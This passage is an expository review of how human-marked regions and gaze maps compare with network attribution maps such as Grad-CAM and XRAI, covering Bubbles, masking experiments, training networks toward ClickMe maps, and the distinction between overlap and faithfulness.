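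Every Grad-CAM map showed the evidence for the correct class, even when the network had chosen another. If the network mistook a lighthouse for an oil rig, the map still marked the evidence for "lighthouse". Each picture therefore has a map for the label that people were supposed to choose. But when the network was wrong, the overlap does not show whether people and the network reached their answers in similar ways, because the map shows evidence for an answer the network did not give.

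### Recognition from the highlighted parts alone

Low overlap has at least three possible explanations. The network may use unsuitable parts of the picture, the attribution map may misrepresent which parts the network uses, or people may be wrong about which parts they need to recognise the picture. One way to investigate is to show people and the network only the highlighted parts and test whether each can still recognise the picture.

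The Bubbles method, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced in 2001, does this without relying on anyone's choice of regions. On each trial, a program covers the picture except for a few soft-edged holes in random places, and the observer tries to classify what is visible. After many trials, each location x gets a score:

$$D(x) = \frac{\text{correct answers when } x \text{ was visible}}{\text{all trials in which } x \text{ was visible}}$$

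If a person is right on 70% of all trials but on 90% of those that reveal an airplane's wing tip, seeing the wing tip must have helped. Gosselin and Schyns also made separate holes for coarse and fine spatial frequencies, which shows the scale of the useful detail as well as its location. Researchers can test a network with the same masks, so its map and the person's map measure the same thing, unlike a gaze map and a Grad-CAM map.

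The method needs many trials. It also measures recognition from fragments, so someone who normally recognises an airplane by its whole outline may switch to the wing tips when the holes break up the outline. A part that is enough for recognition is also not always necessary, since the tail might have worked just as well.

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues used a related test with fixed regions from the same 60 photographs. Each person read a category name, then saw a photograph with all but 5% blacked out and decided whether the two matched. The visible part came from deliberate gaze, from drawn outlines, from Grad-CAM, or from XRAI, another attribution method, which divides the picture into connected regions and then scores each one. In the study's second experiment, with 24 people, mismatched names always came from the most similar category,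 such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows people's errors in that experiment and, in the last column, how often the ResNet-152 had the correct class among its top five when given the same parts of the object pictures.

| Source of the visible part | Errors, objects | Errors, indoor scenes | Errors, landscapes | Network correct, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
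| Drawn outline | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

Grad-CAM's usefulness to people depended on the type of picture. For indoor scenes, its regions worked as well as those chosen by people, perhaps because it often highlighted the dishes on a dining table. For objects, it was worse than all the other methods. XRAI worked well for objects but poorly for indoor scenes.

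The network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from the parts people had outlined, but only six from the parts highlighted by its own Grad-CAM maps. Some of the low overlap on objects may therefore be due to the maps rather than an unusual strategy. Poor recognition from the highlighted parts is compatible with the exact breakdown of a ResNet's score by cell, because blacking out the surroundings removes much of what produced each cell's value.

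The network's results are harder to interpret than people's, because it had not been trained on mostly black pictures. With only 5% of the image visible, it recognised no indoor scenes with any of the four sources, although people made few errors with most of them. It also did much worse than people with the gaze regions, which were often several separate blobs. Müller and colleagues suspect that it did worse because the display was fragmented, which people could ignore.

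The parts of an image that people choose as important are not always the most useful to other people. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked 50 segments of a scene by their importance for classifying it. They gave priority to the object that defined the class, while the network gave more weight to the surroundings. A new group then saw the segments one after another, and needed fewer of them to recognise the scene when the segments appeared in the network's order than in the first group's. The first group may have chosen segments that showed what the label meant rather than those they would need to recognise the scene.

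### Training networks towards human-marked regions

Marked regions are easier to collect in large numbers than gaze. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs from the game ClickMe. In ClickMe, a person uncovers the parts of a picture that seem important until a partner recognises the object. The partner was a VGG-16 network, so players may have learned to uncover what helps a network. In Clicktionary, a smaller set of 200 pictures, both partners were people.

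The researchers compared these maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. A gradient map shows how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would change the class score. They calculated the rank correlation between the human and network maps and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two halves of the human group. DenseNet-121's maps were closest to the human maps, at 38%. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, reached 22%, as did a network with 63% accuracy that processes only patches of 33×33 pixels. Fel and colleagues conclude that networks have become less like people as they have become more accurate.

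Only 42 of the 84 networks had maps that matched the human maps better than a single map averaged over many ClickMe pictures, which is bright in the middle and the same for every picture. Gradient maps can also be noisy at the level of single pixels, while human click maps are much smoother. If the newer networks have noisier gradients, the noise could explain part of the trend, even if these networks rely on the same parts of the picture as older ones.

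Fel and colleagues also tested whether the marked regions helped people. They showed 199 online participants pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible against scrambled noise. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture showed an animal. The test measures how recognition improves as more of the marked region appears. It found the same trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people. Unlike Bubbles, it starts from regions that people had already chosen, so it cannot find useful parts that nobody marked.

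To bring networks closer to people, the researchers added a term to the training loss. If g is the network's gradient map for a picture and φ is the human map, the loss is

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_i \bigl\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \bigr\rVert_2 + L_{class} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

P_i shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the two maps have to match in both coarse layout and detail. z subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign keeps only the places above average. L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and the last term discourages large weights θ. λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the two added terms count.

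When also trained to match the ClickMe maps, VGG-16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer were more accurate on ImageNet and closer to those maps than versions trained only to classify. The closer match to ClickMe is weak evidence by itself, since the training rewarded it directly. The match with the Clicktionary maps also improved, which is better evidence because those maps covered other pictures and came from a game between two people. But both sets of maps reflect people's beliefs about what matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later overview of this work, distinguishes where the important features are from how an observer combines them into a decision. Matching maps are mainly evidence about where the features are.

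Later work on security and biometrics uses gaze as well as marked regions. *VISER* (2026) trains networks to detect fake iris images using heat maps of experts' and non-experts' eye movements. It separates gaze during the first impression from gaze over the whole viewing period, because people may look at different features when they form an initial judgement. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) warns that if annotators differ in skill, training on their marks can push a network toward features that an expert would ignore.

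Few studies compare human and network maps on degraded pictures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* used Grad-CAM to visualise its networks' decisions, but separately from its tests on degraded pictures. The results from sharp photographs may not apply to degraded ones, because blur can change which parts people need as well as where they look.

### Whether people know why they answered

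People can sincerely give a wrong reason for a judgement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their judgements, so they infer a plausible cause. In one of their experiments, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that position had affected them.

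"It has wings" could be an inference of this kind. People know that airplanes have wings, so they could sincerely give this reason even if they recognised the airplane from a pale shape against a blue background. Someone who had only heard the word "airplane" and never seen the picture could say the same.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on what people report and when. People can often describe thoughts they were paying attention to, especially if they speak during the task or immediately afterwards. They are less reliable when explaining what caused something that happened too quickly to notice.

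On this view, people have little to report about how they recognised a clear photograph in a fraction of a second. They may have more to report about a badly degraded one, because someone who hesitates between "bird" and "airplane" and decides after noticing a straight edge has gone through steps they can describe. Kabgere's participants rated nearly all their answers as confident and wrote their reasons afterwards, so their reports probably lack this advantage.

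An experiment could test people's stated reasons by having them explain their answers, then showing them new pictures of airplanes with either the wings or the sky covered. If people who had mentioned the wings or the sky lost more accuracy when that region was covered than when the other was, their reasons would contain information about how they recognise airplanes. If both groups lost the same amount, "wings" might only be a good justification. A single person who still says "airplane" without seeing the wings would prove little, because the wings could have been one of several sufficient cues.

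### Overlap and faithfulness

Overlap measures whether a network's map looks like a human one. Faithfulness measures whether it reflects what the network did. A map can have either property without the other, as a network that labels airplanes by one cue illustrates:

| Cue the network uses | Map highlights the wings | Map highlights the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Wings | Faithful, looks right to people | Unfaithful, looks wrong to people |
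| Sky | Unfaithful, looks right to people | Faithful, looks wrong to people |

If a network relies on the sky, a faithful map should look wrong to someone who expects it to use the wings. An evaluation that rewards overlap with the wings would give a higher score to a map that wrongly highlighted them. *AutoSIGHT* cites a chest X-ray test with the same difficulty. Grad-CAM located signs of disease better than six other methods but far less well than human experts. The maps may have been inaccurate, or the network may have based its answers on something other than the disease, in which case accurate maps would also have scored badly.

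Müller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which maps of human gaze scored higher on a measure of faithfulness to a network than maps from four attribution methods. The people's gaze did not depend on the network's computations, but they had presumably looked at parts of the picture that the network also needed and that the attribution methods had missed. In that case, judging the network by the overlap between its attribution maps and human gaze would have understated how similar it was to people.
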